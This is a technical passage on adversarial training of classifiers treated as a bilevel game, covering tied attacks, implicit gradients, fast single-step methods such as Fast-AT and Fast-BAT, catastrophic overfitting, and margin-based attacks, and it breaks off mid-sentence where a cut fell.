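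Ties between attacks cause larger problems. Suppose the attacker maximises $td$ with $d$ between −1 and 1. It chooses $d = -1$ when $t$ is negative and $d = 1$ when $t$ is positive, and is indifferent at $t = 0$. If the defender's loss is also $td$, its worst-case loss is $|t|$, which has a kink at zero but no jump, because tied attacks give the defender the same loss. If the defender's loss is $t^2 + d$, it jumps from about −1 to about 1 as $t$ passes zero. The implicit gradient is zero on both sides, so even an exact full gradient doesn't reveal the jump.

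The optimistic rule breaks such ties in the defender's favour, and the pessimistic rule breaks them against the defender. With $B(\theta)$ for the set of the attacker's best responses, the two versions of the problem are

$$\min_\theta \min_{\phi\in B(\theta)} f(\theta,\phi) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_\theta \max_{\phi\in B(\theta)} f(\theta,\phi).$$

Suppose a mail provider is choosing between two spam filters. Against filter A, a spammer is indifferent between an attack that causes the provider a loss of 1 and one that causes a loss of 6. Against filter B, the spammer always uses an attack that causes a loss of 3. An optimistic provider chooses A because it assumes the spammer will use the less harmful of the two attacks, while a pessimistic provider assumes the more harmful one and chooses B.

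The pessimistic version is still milder than min-max, because it takes the maximum only over the attacker's favourite attacks, while min-max takes it over every allowed attack. Some models of spammers use the pessimistic version, but it can lack a solution. With the loss $t^2 + d$, a pessimistic defender expects a loss of 1 at $t = 0$. As a negative $t$ approaches zero, the expected loss approaches −1 but never reaches it, so no choice of $t$ is best.

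Neural networks also break two of the theorem's conditions. Many use ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero and put kinks in the loss. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a version of the theorem that allows such kinks but still requires at least one optimal attack. If the defender treats a suboptimal attack as optimal, the computed direction can be zero, which stops training even though the model could still improve.

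PGD is not guaranteed to find an optimal attack. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that Danskin's theorem therefore "does not strictly apply", but that adversarial training still seems to work well in practice. The opposed game shows a possible reason. If the attacker stops halfway, at $d = t/2$, a defender who treats this attack as fixed chooses $t = 0.8$ instead of 2/3. Against a full attack, the loss at 0.8 is 0.36, compared with 0.33 at the optimum. The error in the gradient in this game is $t - d$, the distance between the attack and the best one, so it shrinks as the attack improves. In the second game, the error is 1 even when the attack is perfect.

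### When tied attacks mislead the defender

Mądry and colleagues used Danskin's theorem to justify training on PGD attacks. They stated as a corollary that if an attack reaches the maximum and the loss has a nonzero gradient there, a step against this gradient lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) shows that the corollary is false, even though the objectives are exactly opposed.

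Their counterexample to the corollary is the loss $td$ with $d$ between −1 and 1. At $t = 0$ every attack gives a loss of zero, so every attack is a best response. If the defender trains on $d = 1$, the gradient is 1, and a step with learning rate $\beta$ moves $t$ to $-\beta$. The worst-case loss $|t|$ rises from 0 to $\beta$, however small $\beta$ is. The theorem gives the right answer here because it takes the maximum over all tied attacks, while the corollary uses only one.

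In that example, $t = 0$ was already the defender's best choice, but the same thing can happen when improvement is possible. Suppose the model has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, both at zero, and two attacks tie, with losses $2a + b$ and $-2a + b$. Training on the first attack with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the model to $a = -0.2$, $b = -0.1$. The first loss falls to −0.5, but the second rises to 0.3, so the worst case is now worse, even though lowering $b$ alone would have reduced both losses.

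Latorre and colleagues proposed a method, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), that finds such a step. The defender collects $M$ strong attacks, computes the parameter gradient $g_m$ of the loss under each one, and looks for the weighted average with the smallest length:

$$\alpha^* = \arg\min_{\alpha} \Big\| \sum_{m=1}^M \alpha_m g_m \Big\|^2, \qquad \alpha_m \ge 0,\quad \sum_m \alpha_m = 1.$$

It then steps against this average. In the example above, the gradients are $(2, 1)$ and $(-2, 1)$ and the shortest average is $(0, 1)$, so the step lowers only $b$. If the shortest average is zero, no direction reduces the loss under all the attacks at once. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) states the underlying result that, for losses that are convex in the parameters, the possible slopes of the worst-case loss at a tie are exactly the weighted averages of the gradients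 under the tied attacks.

DDi requires $M$ attacks and $M$ parameter gradients in every training step. This takes especially long for text, where searching for altered sentences is slow. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) therefore adapts DDi to text classifiers by attacking the numerical vectors that represent the words.

Near-ties appear to be common in real networks. In *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, a talk on this work, Cevher compared attacks that started from different random points around the same image. They ended far apart but with similar losses. Mądry and colleagues had seen the same clustering of losses and taken it as a sign that PGD finds nearly the true maximum. Even if they are right, training on one attack can neglect others that are almost as strong. The losses need not be exactly equal for this to matter,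 because with a learning rate of 0.1 the step in the two-parameter example would do harm even if the second attack started with a slightly lower loss.

The practical benefit of the correction is modest so far. In CIFAR-10 networks with smooth units and no batch normalisation (a common layer that rescales internal values), Latorre and colleagues found that DDi raised robustness faster than PGD early in training and was more stable. PGD training still performed better in networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, which they wrote that current theory cannot explain.

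### Computing the attacker's response

When the objectives are not opposed, the defender needs the second term of the gradient or a method that avoids computing it. Zhang and colleagues divide the available methods into implicit differentiation, unrolling and value-function methods.

**Implicit differentiation** uses the fact that the attacker's slope is zero at its best response. With $g$ for what the attacker minimises, $\nabla_\phi g(\theta,\phi^*(\theta)) = 0$ for every $\theta$. Differentiating this equation with respect to $\theta$ and rearranging gives

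$$\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta} = -\big[\nabla^2_{\phi\phi}\, g\big]^{-1} \nabla^2_{\phi\theta}\, g.$$

In the second game, $g = d^2/2 - td$, so the two second derivatives are 1 and −1, and the formula gives the correct value of 1.

The matrix in square brackets is the Hessian, which holds the second derivatives of the attacker's objective. For an image of 3,072 numbers, it has about 9.4 million entries. Practical methods avoid inverting it. The conjugate gradient method solves for the required product step by step, and needs the most computation of the approximations that Zhang and colleagues list. The approximation that needs the least treats the network's own contribution to the Hessian as zero, on the grounds that ReLU networks are piecewise linear.

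The formula also needs an attacker's objective that curves upwards in every direction, which a neural network's loss rarely does. A common fix adds a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\phi\|^2$ to the objective, but this changes the attacker's response. With $\lambda = 1$, the attacker in the second game would choose $d = t/2$ instead of $d = t$. Limits on the attack are a further problem because the slope of the attacker's objective need not be zero at a limit. If the limits are linear, the defender can instead differentiate the conditions for a constrained optimum. Fast-BAT simplifies the attacker's problem so that the resulting gradient has a closed form.

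**Unrolling** replaces the best response with the result of $K$ attack steps and differentiates through all of them. If $Z_k$ is the derivative of the attack after $k$ steps with respect to the parameters, then

$$Z_k = \frac{\partial \phi_k}{\partial \phi_{k-1}}\, Z_{k-1} + \frac{\partial \phi_k}{\partial \theta}, \qquad Z_0 = 0.$$

Suppose the attacker in the second game starts at $d = 0$ and moves by half its gradient at each step. After one step $d = 0.5t$, and after two $d = 0.75t$, so two unrolled steps give an implicit gradient of 0.75. The defender then chooses $t = 0.625$. Its loss against the attacker's full response is 0.766, close to the optimal 0.75.

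Unrolling needs no inverse, but it takes more computation as $K$ grows. Computing $Z_k$ forwards means carrying the full matrix from step to step. Working backwards from the last step requires only vectors, but every intermediate attack has to be kept in memory. A defender can save memory by differentiating through only the last few steps, but this makes the gradient less accurate.

The usual PGD attack is poorly suited to unrolling because each step uses only the sign of the gradient, and the sign function is flat everywhere except at zero. Zhang and colleagues note that unrolling such steps gives an implicit gradient of zero if the starting point does not depend on the model. The attack still responds to the model, but in jumps that the derivative does not capture. If the attacker has its own objective, unrolling sign steps therefore produces the same wrong update as ignoring the response.

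*Adversarial Regularization as Stackelberg Game* (Zuo, Liang and colleagues, 2021) applied unrolling to language models. As in TRADES, the defender minimises its ordinary loss plus a penalty for changes in the model's output, but here the attacker perturbs the vectors that represent words. Its method, SALT, differentiates through a few plain gradient steps. SALT never builds the large matrices, and each product it needs takes two backward passes through the network.

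They tested translation with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations, averaging three runs:

| Method | English–Vietnamese | German–English | French–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.3 | 34.7 | 38.2 |
| SMART | 31.5 | 35.5 | 38.9 |
| SALT | 32.8 | 36.8 | 39.7 |

SMART uses a similar penalty but treats the attack as fixed. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, SALT averaged 84.5, at least 0.7 points higher than the other methods in the comparison.

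Zuo and colleagues attribute the gain to replacing a zero-sum game with a leader-follower game. But their attacker still maximises the same penalty that the defender minimises, so by Danskin's theorem the extra term would vanish if the attack were optimal. The term matters here because the attacker stops after a few steps. The same effect appears in the opposed game, where a defender who accounts for an attacker stopping at $d = t/2$ chooses $t \approx 0.73$ instead of 0.8. SALT was meant to improve results on unaltered text, and its scores are for such text, so they are not evidence that the models resist attacks.

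**Value-function methods** turn the attacker's problem into a constraint:

$$\min_{\theta,\phi} f(\theta,\phi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad g(\theta,\phi) \le \min_{\phi'} g(\theta,\phi').$$

The constraint requires $\phi$ to be at least as good for the attacker as any other attack. In the second game it becomes $(t-d)^2/2 \le 0$, so $d = t$. In practice the defender can add a penalty $\lambda(t-d)^2/2$ to its loss and minimise over $t$ and $d$ together. This gives the correct $t = 0.5$ for any positive $\lambda$, but $d$ is too low by $1/\lambda$.

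Value-function methods can work without second derivatives and can handle limits on the attack and tied responses. Because the defender's problem also chooses $\phi$, it resolves ties optimistically. These methods are weaker when training uses random batches of data. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, ordinary implicit methods with the best guarantees need a number of gradient evaluations proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$ to reduce the expected squared gradient to $\epsilon$, while F²SA, a value-function method for the same setting, needs $1/\epsilon^{7/2}$. At $\epsilon = 0.01$, ignoring constants, that is ten million evaluations instead of ten thousand. These are proven upper bounds, so the difference in practice may be smaller.

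Zhang and colleagues also measured what the extra term is worth in meta-learning, a bilevel problem without an attacker. The upper level chooses starting parameters for a model, and the lower level fine-tunes the model on a few examples of a new task. On Mini-ImageNet, with five classes to tell apart, they found:

| Treatment of the lower level | Accuracy, 1 example per class | Time (minutes) | Accuracy, 5 examples per class | Time (minutes) |
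|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the implicit gradient | 46.39% | 4.32 | 54.45% | 4.93 |
| Unrolling | 48.77% | 15.5 | 55.72% | 15.9 |
| Implicit differentiation | 49.31% | 11.6 | 54.71% | 13.3 |

With one example per class, the full gradient added between two and three percentage points but took roughly three times the computing time. With five examples per class, implicit differentiation added only 0.26 points. The second term's benefit depends on the problem, so a defender has reason to measure it before committing to the extra computation.

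### Treating the attacker as a black box

All of these methods need access to the attacker's objective or algorithm, but a defender may have only the attacks, for example from a commercial testing tool. *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* (Qiu, Khanduri and Liu, 2026) proposes a method called LeGo-BiO for this case. The defender changes one model parameter by a small amount $s$, requests a new attack and measures how far the attack has moved. Dividing this movement by $s$ estimates one column of the implicit gradient. The defender multiplies the column by the sensitivity of its own loss to the attack, which it knows, and adds the direct term. In the second game, moving $t$ from 0.5 to 0.6 moves the attack from 0.5 to 0.6, which gives the correct implicit gradient of 1.

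Qiu and colleagues tested LeGo-BiO on CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet-18, a mid-sized image classifier, and changes of up to 10/255. They measured robust accuracy with a 50-step PGD attack restarted ten times. For comparison, they also trained with Fast-BAT and two other fast methods, Fast-AT and Fast-AT-GA.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LeGo-BiO | 77.18% | 39.08% |
| Fast-BAT | 76.04% | 39.84% |
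| Fast-AT-GA | 71.40% | 36.44% |
| Fast-AT | 73.34% | 32.56% |

LeGo-BiO did about as well as Fast-BAT without using the attacker's objective. But the attacker in this experiment was PGD on the defender's own cross-entropy, so the game was still min-max. Against an optimal attack, the term that LeGo-BiO estimates would be zero, and a defender could get the right gradient from the returned attacks alone. The experiment shows that the method does no obvious harm in the opposed case, but doesn't test it against an attacker with a different goal, where the estimate would be needed.

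Computation time is also a serious obstacle for networks of this size. A full pass over the parameters needs one attack per parameter plus one more, and this network has 11,172,170 of them. Even at a millisecond per attack, one pass would take about three hours. Qiu and colleagues recommend the full method only for problems with a moderate number of upper-level variables. For large networks they suggest changing a few randomly chosen parameters at a time, which their convergence proof does not cover. The proof also assumes a single best response that varies smoothly with the model, and the near-ties that Cevher reported make this doubtful for image classifiers.

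The method fits better when the defender controls only a few numbers. In another experiment, the upper level set two weights, one for each group of training examples, and the black box was the fine-tuning of a billion-parameter language model. With two weights, a full pass needs three fine-tuned models. LeGo-BiO reached a training loss comparable to that of methods with full access to the fine-tuning objective. A mail provider that tunes two or three thresholds against an unknown spammer would be in a similar position, as long as it could observe how the spammer responds to each setting.

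## A fast attacker with its own objective

Most of the computation in adversarial training goes into the attack, so researchers have tried to cut the attack to a single step. Zhang and colleagues describe one such method as a game in which the attacker has its own objective. The attacker still tries to raise the defender's loss, but it uses a simplified approximation of that loss.

### Training on a single step

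Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, replaced the usual PGD loop with a single signed gradient step. Their method, now called Fast-AT, is PGD with $K = 1$ and step size $\alpha$, where each entry of the starting perturbation is drawn at random between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. Training takes two forward-backward passes per batch, compared with eight for a seven-step attack.

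The single step is older than PGD. Goodfellow and colleagues had introduced it as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which starts from the unaltered image, but networks trained on it had no resistance to PGD. Wong and colleagues found that the outcome depends on the starting point and the step size. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255 and tested them with a 50-step PGD attack restarted ten times:

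| Start | Step size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

In both failures, the attack moves pixel values to the limit. A step of 16/255 moves even a value that starts at −8/255 up to +8/255, so the model never trains on smaller changes. With a step of 10/255, about three values in eight stop short of the limit. Wong and colleagues concluded that training attacks need to cover the whole attack set.

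Fast-AT reached 45% robust accuracy in 6.3 minutes on one graphics card. The public code of Mądry and colleagues, which uses a different network, ran for almost 83 hours on the same card. But most of this speedup came from changes other than the single step. Seven-step training with Fast-AT's network, learning-rate schedule and low-precision arithmetic took 17.5 minutes to reach 45%, so the single step made training about 2.8 times faster. Seven-step training reached 50.69% when it ran longer.

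### Catastrophic overfitting

The two zeros in the table result from catastrophic overfitting, in which a model suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks but still resists the single-step attack used in training. This loss often happens within one epoch (a full pass through the training data), whereas robust overfitting is a gradual decline.

Robey, Cevher and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on FGSM attacks. Its final accuracy was 75.43% on unaltered images, 94.22% under FGSM and 1.49% under ten-step PGD. The FGSM attack had started to make images easier to classify.

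This is possible because a single step tests the loss at only one point near each image, so the model can lower its loss there without lowering it elsewhere in the attack set. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi et al., 2026) demonstrated this by attacking a collapsed network with single steps of different sizes. The network's accuracy dropped sharply with a step of 2/255 but stayed high with the larger step of 6/255.

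Allowing larger perturbations makes the problem worse, because the gradient at the starting point is less reliable over a longer step. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Fast-AT's robust accuracy fell sharply when the perturbation limit rose above 8/255. Early stopping, which keeps the most robust version of the model found during training, recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) examined a collapse by saving an FGSM-trained network every 100 batches. Between two checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. A running average of the network's weights stayed robust throughout. When Pan moved in small steps from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, the training loss never changed by more than 7.5%, but 69% to 77% of the robustness disappeared.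 Once the single-step attack stops finding harmful changes to the inputs, the training loss no longer estimates the worst-case loss well, and its gradient does little to restore robustness.

Researchers still disagree about what causes the collapse. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) attributes it to the model forgetting features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares it to a backdoor attack, in which a model learns to react to a hidden trigger.

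An early remedy was to make the loss easier to attack in one step. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, measured how well the gradients at an image and at a random nearby point $x+\eta$ line up:

$$\mathbb E\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big].$$

If this value is close to 1, the gradient has nearly the same direction throughout the attack set, and one step works almost as well as many. Their method, GradAlign, rewards high alignment during training and prevents the collapse at larger limits. Fast-AT with this addition, called Fast-AT-GA, is slow because the defender has to differentiate the gradients themselves.

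### Fast-AT as a bilevel problem

Zhang and colleagues asked which problem Fast-AT actually solves, given that one step does not find the maximum in the min-max formula. Write $\ell(\theta,\delta)$ for the training loss on the attacked image and $z$ for the random start. They showed that the Fast-AT attack is the exact solution of

$$\min_{\delta\in\mathcal S}\; -(\delta-z)^\top \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \ell(\theta,z)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\delta-z\|^2.$$

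The first term rewards the attacker for moving each pixel value in the direction that raises the loss. The second is a penalty for moving far from $z$. With $s$ for the vector of signs, completing the square turns this objective into

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\Big\|\delta - \Big(z+\frac{1}{\lambda}s\Big)\Big\|^2 + \text{constant}.$$

The best allowed $\delta$ is therefore the point of $\mathcal S$ closest to $z+s/\lambda$, which is $\Pi_{\mathcal S}(z+s/\lambda)$. Setting $\lambda = 1/\alpha$ gives the Fast-AT step.

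Fast-AT is thus a bilevel method whose attacker uses a linear approximation of the loss. The same algebra turns any single projected step into the solution of a quadratic problem, so the bilevel form doesn't mean that Fast-AT has a hidden objective. The penalty only keeps the attack near the point where the approximation is accurate, and doesn't represent a burden on a real attacker.

The bilevel form includes an implicit gradient, which measures how the attack changes as the model changes. In Fast-AT, as in unrolled PGD, this gradient is zero almost everywhere because the attack uses only the sign of the loss gradient. For example, if a change in the model raises the slope of the loss with respect to one pixel from 0.001 to 0.002, the sign is still +1 and the attack on that pixel stays the same.

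### Building Fast-BAT

Zhang and colleagues' alternative, Fast Bilevel Adversarial Training (Fast-BAT), uses the gradient itself instead of its sign. The attacker now solves

$$\min_{\delta\in\mathcal S}\; -(\delta-z)^\top \nabla_\delta \ell(\theta,z) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\delta-z\|^2,$$

and the same completion of the square gives its response:

$$\delta^*(\theta) = \Pi_{\mathcal S}\Big(z+\frac{1}{\lambda}\nabla_\delta\ell(\theta,z)\Big).$$

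At a limit of 8/255, they set $\lambda = 255/5000$. If $z$ is zero in some pixel value, a slope of 0.001 moves that value by 5/255 and a slope of 0.0011 moves it by 5.5/255, so the attack now changes smoothly with the model. A slope of 0.002 would move the value by 10/255, but the projection stops it at 8/255.

The defender can find the implicit gradient one pixel value at a time. If the response $\delta_i^*$ lies strictly inside its limits, the projection has no effect on it, and its derivative is $1/\lambda$ times the derivative of the slope with respect to $\theta$. If the projection has stopped it at a limit, its derivative is zero. Zhang and colleagues obtained the same rule from the general conditions for a constrained optimum, in which a limit that the solution touches is called an active constraint. In matrix form,

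$$\Big(\frac{d\delta^*}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\nabla_{\theta\delta}\,\ell(\theta,\delta^*)\,H.$$

Here $\nabla_{\theta\delta}\,\ell$ contains the derivatives of the pixel slopes with respect to the parameters. $H$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each pixel value inside its limits and a 0 for each value at a limit. The formula evaluates the slopes at $\delta^*$ instead of $z$, which makes little difference if the loss is close to linear between the two.

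The model update then has two parts:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta_1 \nabla_\theta\ell(\theta,\delta^*) - \frac{\beta_2}{\lambda}\,\nabla_{\theta\delta}\,\ell(\theta,\delta^*)\,H\,\nabla_\delta\ell(\theta,\delta^*).$$

The first part is the ordinary update with the attack held fixed, and the second accounts for the attacker's response. The chain rule would give both parts the same learning rate, but Zhang and colleagues set $\beta_2 = 0.1\lambda\beta_1$, which is only about 0.5% of $\beta_1$ at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Fast-BAT therefore does not follow the exact gradient of its bilevel problem.

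The second part has a simpler interpretation. With the attack held fixed, the product after $\beta_2/\lambda$ is the gradient with respect to $\theta$ of

$$\frac12\sum_{i\ \text{inside its limits}}\Big(\frac{\partial \ell(\theta,\delta^*)}{\partial\delta_i}\Big)^2.$$

Fast-BAT therefore trains on attacked images and also penalises steep slopes in the loss with respect to the pixels that the attack left inside their limits. If those slopes are steep, a longer attack could have done more damage. Zhang and colleagues stress that Fast-BAT needs no explicit regularisation like GradAlign's, but its extra term acts as a regulariser when the objectives are opposed. They also found that Fast-BAT kept gradient alignment almost as high as Fast-AT-GA did, without directly rewarding alignment.

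The Fast-BAT paper argues that the limits on the attack make the extra term necessary even when the attacker's loss is exactly $-\ell$. This is wrong for an optimal attack, where the term vanishes by Danskin's theorem. The term matters in Fast-BAT, as in SALT, because the attacker stops early.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Zhang and colleagues trained PreActResNet-18 networks for 20 epochs with early stopping and averaged ten trials. The robust accuracies below are under AutoAttack, with the same limit in training and testing:

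| Method | Clean, 8/255 | Robust, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | Robust, 16/255 | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-AT | 82.39% | 41.87% | 44.15% | 12.49% | 23.1 |
| Fast-AT-GA | 79.71% | 43.24% | 58.29% | 17.97% | 75.3 |
| Fast-BAT | 79.97% | 45.19% | 68.16% | 18.79% | 61.4 |

At 8/255, Fast-BAT's robust accuracy was 3.3 percentage points higher than Fast-AT's, but its clean accuracy was 2.4 points lower and it took 2.7 times as long to train. At 16/255, its robust accuracy was only 0.8 points higher than Fast-AT-GA's, but its clean accuracy was almost ten points higher.

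These results depend on the choice of $z$ as well as on the implicit gradient. By default, Fast-BAT chooses $z$ by taking an extra gradient step, without taking the sign of the gradient, and builds its approximation around that point. With a purely random $z$ at 16/255, Fast-BAT itself suffered catastrophic overfitting. Its clean accuracy was 43.42% and its accuracy under 50-step PGD was 21.25%, almost the same as Fast-AT's 44.15% and 21.83%. With the extra step, accuracy under PGD was 27.69%.

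Because of this extra step, training on two ordinary PGD steps is a closer comparison for Fast-BAT than Fast-AT is. Fast-BAT still had higher accuracy under AutoAttack, with 45.19% against 41.73% at 8/255 and 18.79% against 15.40% at 16/255. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the implicit gradient, though, because the two methods also take different kinds of step.

Seven-step training was more robust than any of the fast methods, at 47.05% and 22.99%. Zhang and colleagues reported that it took 121.5 minutes and Fast-BAT took 20.5, but this probably overstates how much time Fast-BAT saves. Their seven-step training took 16 times as long as Fast-AT, while Wong and colleagues found that it took about four times as long per epoch when both methods used the same speed-ups. At that ratio, Fast-BAT would save only about a third of the time.

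### The pseudo-bilevel objection

Robey, Cevher and colleagues call this formulation "pseudo-bilevel". In a bilevel problem, the model's parameters alone determine the attacker's objective. In Fast-BAT, the objective also depends on $z$, so it can change for the same model each time the algorithm draws a new starting point.

They are right about the definition, but the problem is easy to fix. Once the algorithm has drawn a starting point, the attacker's problem is well defined and has exactly one solution. The defender can minimise the average loss over all starting points, which is a bilevel problem with a random element. The default version needs one more correction, because the extra step makes $z$ depend on the model and the implicit gradient formula omits this dependence.

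The objection matters more when we use Fast-BAT to draw conclusions about real attackers. The objective of Fast-BAT's attacker changes with a random number because it only approximates the defender's loss, whereas a spammer wants sales regardless. Better scores for Fast-BAT are therefore evidence about how to approximate a min-max problem with little compute, and they don't support replacing the min-max goal.

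### Single-step training since 2022

Newer single-step methods have almost caught up with multi-step training on CIFAR-10. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, retrained 21 methods with the same network, data and training schedule. These are some of their AutoAttack accuracies at 8/255, averaged over three runs:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
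| Multi-step PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 26.90% | 7,027 |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 14.41% | 2,937 |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 2,605 |
| FGSM-PCO | 48.52% | 19.97% | 2,997 |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 5,612 |
| Fast-AT | 43.09% | 21.42% | 1,902 |

LIET, which removes information about the label to prevent the collapse, came within half a point of multi-step training while taking 37% as long. NuAT penalises differences between the model's outputs on unaltered and attacked images. It did slightly better than LIET on CIFAR-10 but failed on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Fast-AT remained unstable, with a standard deviation of 5.33 points across runs on CIFAR-10.

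Pan and Yao write that single-step methods can match or surpass multi-step PGD training. The single-step methods easily surpass PGD training without weight averaging, which scored 44.33% on CIFAR-10, but PGD training with averaging is the fairer comparison because the single-step methods also use averaging.

Fast-BAT is not in the benchmark, and its 2022 scores are not comparable because the benchmark's networks were trained for 100 epochs with weight averaging and softened labels. FGSM-PCO, which also treats preventing catastrophic overfitting as a bilevel problem, ranked tenth on CIFAR-10 and near the bottom on CIFAR-100. A bilevel formulation has therefore not been enough to produce the best fast method.

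In November 2026, Pan reported 50.45% on CIFAR-10 and 27.15% on CIFAR-100 with a method that repairs the collapse after it begins. The method checks the model with ten-step PGD after every epoch and resets the weights to their running average if robust accuracy has fallen more than eight points below its best value. Training took 1.05 hours, compared with about two hours for multi-step PGD.

Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the resets, and none of four collapsed with them. Pan calculates that, with so few runs, the true failure rate with resets could still be as high as 53%. The timing of the reset also matters. In one run, a threshold of ten points instead of eight delayed the first reset by an epoch, and the final AutoAttack accuracy was 7.94% instead of 50.61%.

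Good results on CIFAR-10 also don't guarantee good results on other kinds of images. On PathMNIST, a collection of medical tissue images, Teymourian and colleagues found that two earlier single-step methods, N-FGSM and AAER, had 1.90% and 1.89% accuracy under AutoAttack, while their own method, SORA, had 35.54%. They used the same SORA settings on every dataset, but could not find settings for the earlier methods that worked on both PathMNIST and CIFAR-10.

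SORA adjusts the step size to the curvature of the loss. Let $g$ be the gradient with respect to the image before the attack step and $g'$ the gradient after it. The defender needs both anyway, the first for the attack and the second as a by-product of updating the model. SORA computes

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{sign}(g)^\top g'}{\|g\|_1}, \qquad \alpha^* = \min\Big(\alpha_{\max},\; \frac{0.02}{1-r}\Big),$$

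where $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in $g$. If the loss is linear, the two gradients are equal and $r = 1$, so SORA uses the largest step, 16/255. If the slope along the step has halved, $r = 0.5$ and the limit drops to about 10/255. SORA averages $r$ over recent batches and then draws a random step size between zero and $\alpha^*$ for each pixel value, so the model cannot adapt to one fixed distance. On CIFAR-10 it used the largest step almost throughout training, but on PathMNIST it kept adjusting.

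## When the attacker's loss is a poor stand-in for its goal

Fast-BAT and the other single-step methods approximate the maximum of the defender's cross-entropy, but even an attack that reaches the exact maximum may not cause an error. Robey, Cevher and colleagues argue that cross-entropy suits the defender but not the attacker, so the two should optimise different losses.

### A high loss without an error

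They point out that cross-entropy divided by 0.69 is an upper bound on the error count, which is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. A defender who lowers this bound also limits the errors, but an attacker who raises it may gain nothing, because the bound can be high while the error count is still zero.

Suppose a classifier has ten classes and the attacker can produce either of two outputs:

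| | Correct class | Other classes | Cross-entropy | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output A | 0.11 | one at 0.09, eight at 0.10 | 2.21 | Correct |
| Output B | 0.49 | one at 0.51, eight at 0 | 0.71 | Wrong |

An attacker who maximises cross-entropy chooses A and fails, even though B would have succeeded.

To see where the conflict comes from, let $f_\theta(x)_j$ be the model's raw score for class $j$, and define the negative margin of each wrong class as

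$$M_j(\delta) = f_\theta(x+\delta)_j - f_\theta(x+\delta)_y.$$

The model makes an error when at least one of these margins is positive. Cross-entropy combines all of them:

$$L = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{j\ne y} e^{M_j}\Big).$$

In output A, all nine margins are slightly negative, but together they raise the loss more than the single positive margin in output B does.

The attacker's loss and its goal can conflict only when there are at least three classes, because with two there is only one margin, $M$, and the loss $L = \ln(1+e^{M})$ rises whenever $M$ does. With $K$ classes, a correct answer can have any loss below $\ln K$, and an incorrect one can have any loss from $\ln 2$ upwards. For ten classes, a loss between 0.69 and 2.30 could therefore come from either a correct or an incorrect answer. For 1,000 classes, the upper end is 6.91.

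Robey, Cevher and colleagues also constructed a classifier on which the cross-entropy attack fails. It takes a pair of numbers $(x_1, x_2)$ and gives its three classes the scores $-x_2$, $-x_1$ and $x_1$. The input $(0, -1)$ belongs to class 1 and gets the scores 1, 0 and 0. The attacker may move it up to 0.8 in any direction. Cross-entropy reaches its maximum of 0.97 at $(0, -0.2)$, where the scores are 0.2, 0 and 0, so the classifier still correctly predicts class 1. A diagonal move to about $(0.57, -0.43)$ gives the scores 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so the classifier wrongly predicts class 3, even though the loss is only 0.92. More steps or restarts would not help the cross-entropy attacker, because it has already found the true maximum of its loss.

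They conclude that the usual surrogate "voids all guarantees on the robustness of trained classifiers". This goes too far. Let $\delta_M$ be the allowed change that makes the largest margin as large as possible. If any allowed change causes an error, then $\delta_M$ does too, so the loss at $\delta_M$ is at least $\ln 2$. It follows that

$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}\,[\text{error at }\delta] \;\le\; \frac{L(\delta_M)}{\ln 2} \;\le\; \frac{\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S} L(\delta)}{\ln 2}.$$

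Standard adversarial training minimises the quantity on the right, which still limits the error rate if the defender can make it small. The margin attack gives a tighter bound (1.03 instead of 3.18 in the ten-class example). Cross-entropy causes harm when the loss stays high, as it does for many images in practice. The attack can then miss errors, so the defender doesn't train on them and overestimates the model's robustness.

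### From margins to BETA

Unlike the error count, the margins have useful gradients, and they contain the same information about errors. Leaving exact ties aside, an allowed change that causes an error exists exactly when

$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}\,\max_{j\ne y} M_j(\delta) \;=\; \max_{j\ne y}\,\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S} M_j(\delta)$$

is positive, and the change that reaches the maximum is then a successful attack. Swapping the two maxima splits the problem into $K-1$ separate ones, each with a single wrong class as its target.

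Robey, Cevher and colleagues start from the min-max problem on the error count, then give each player a loss it can optimise. The "non-zero-sum" in their title describes only these losses, while the players' goals are still exactly opposite.

Their attack, BETA (Best Targeted Attack), works as follows.

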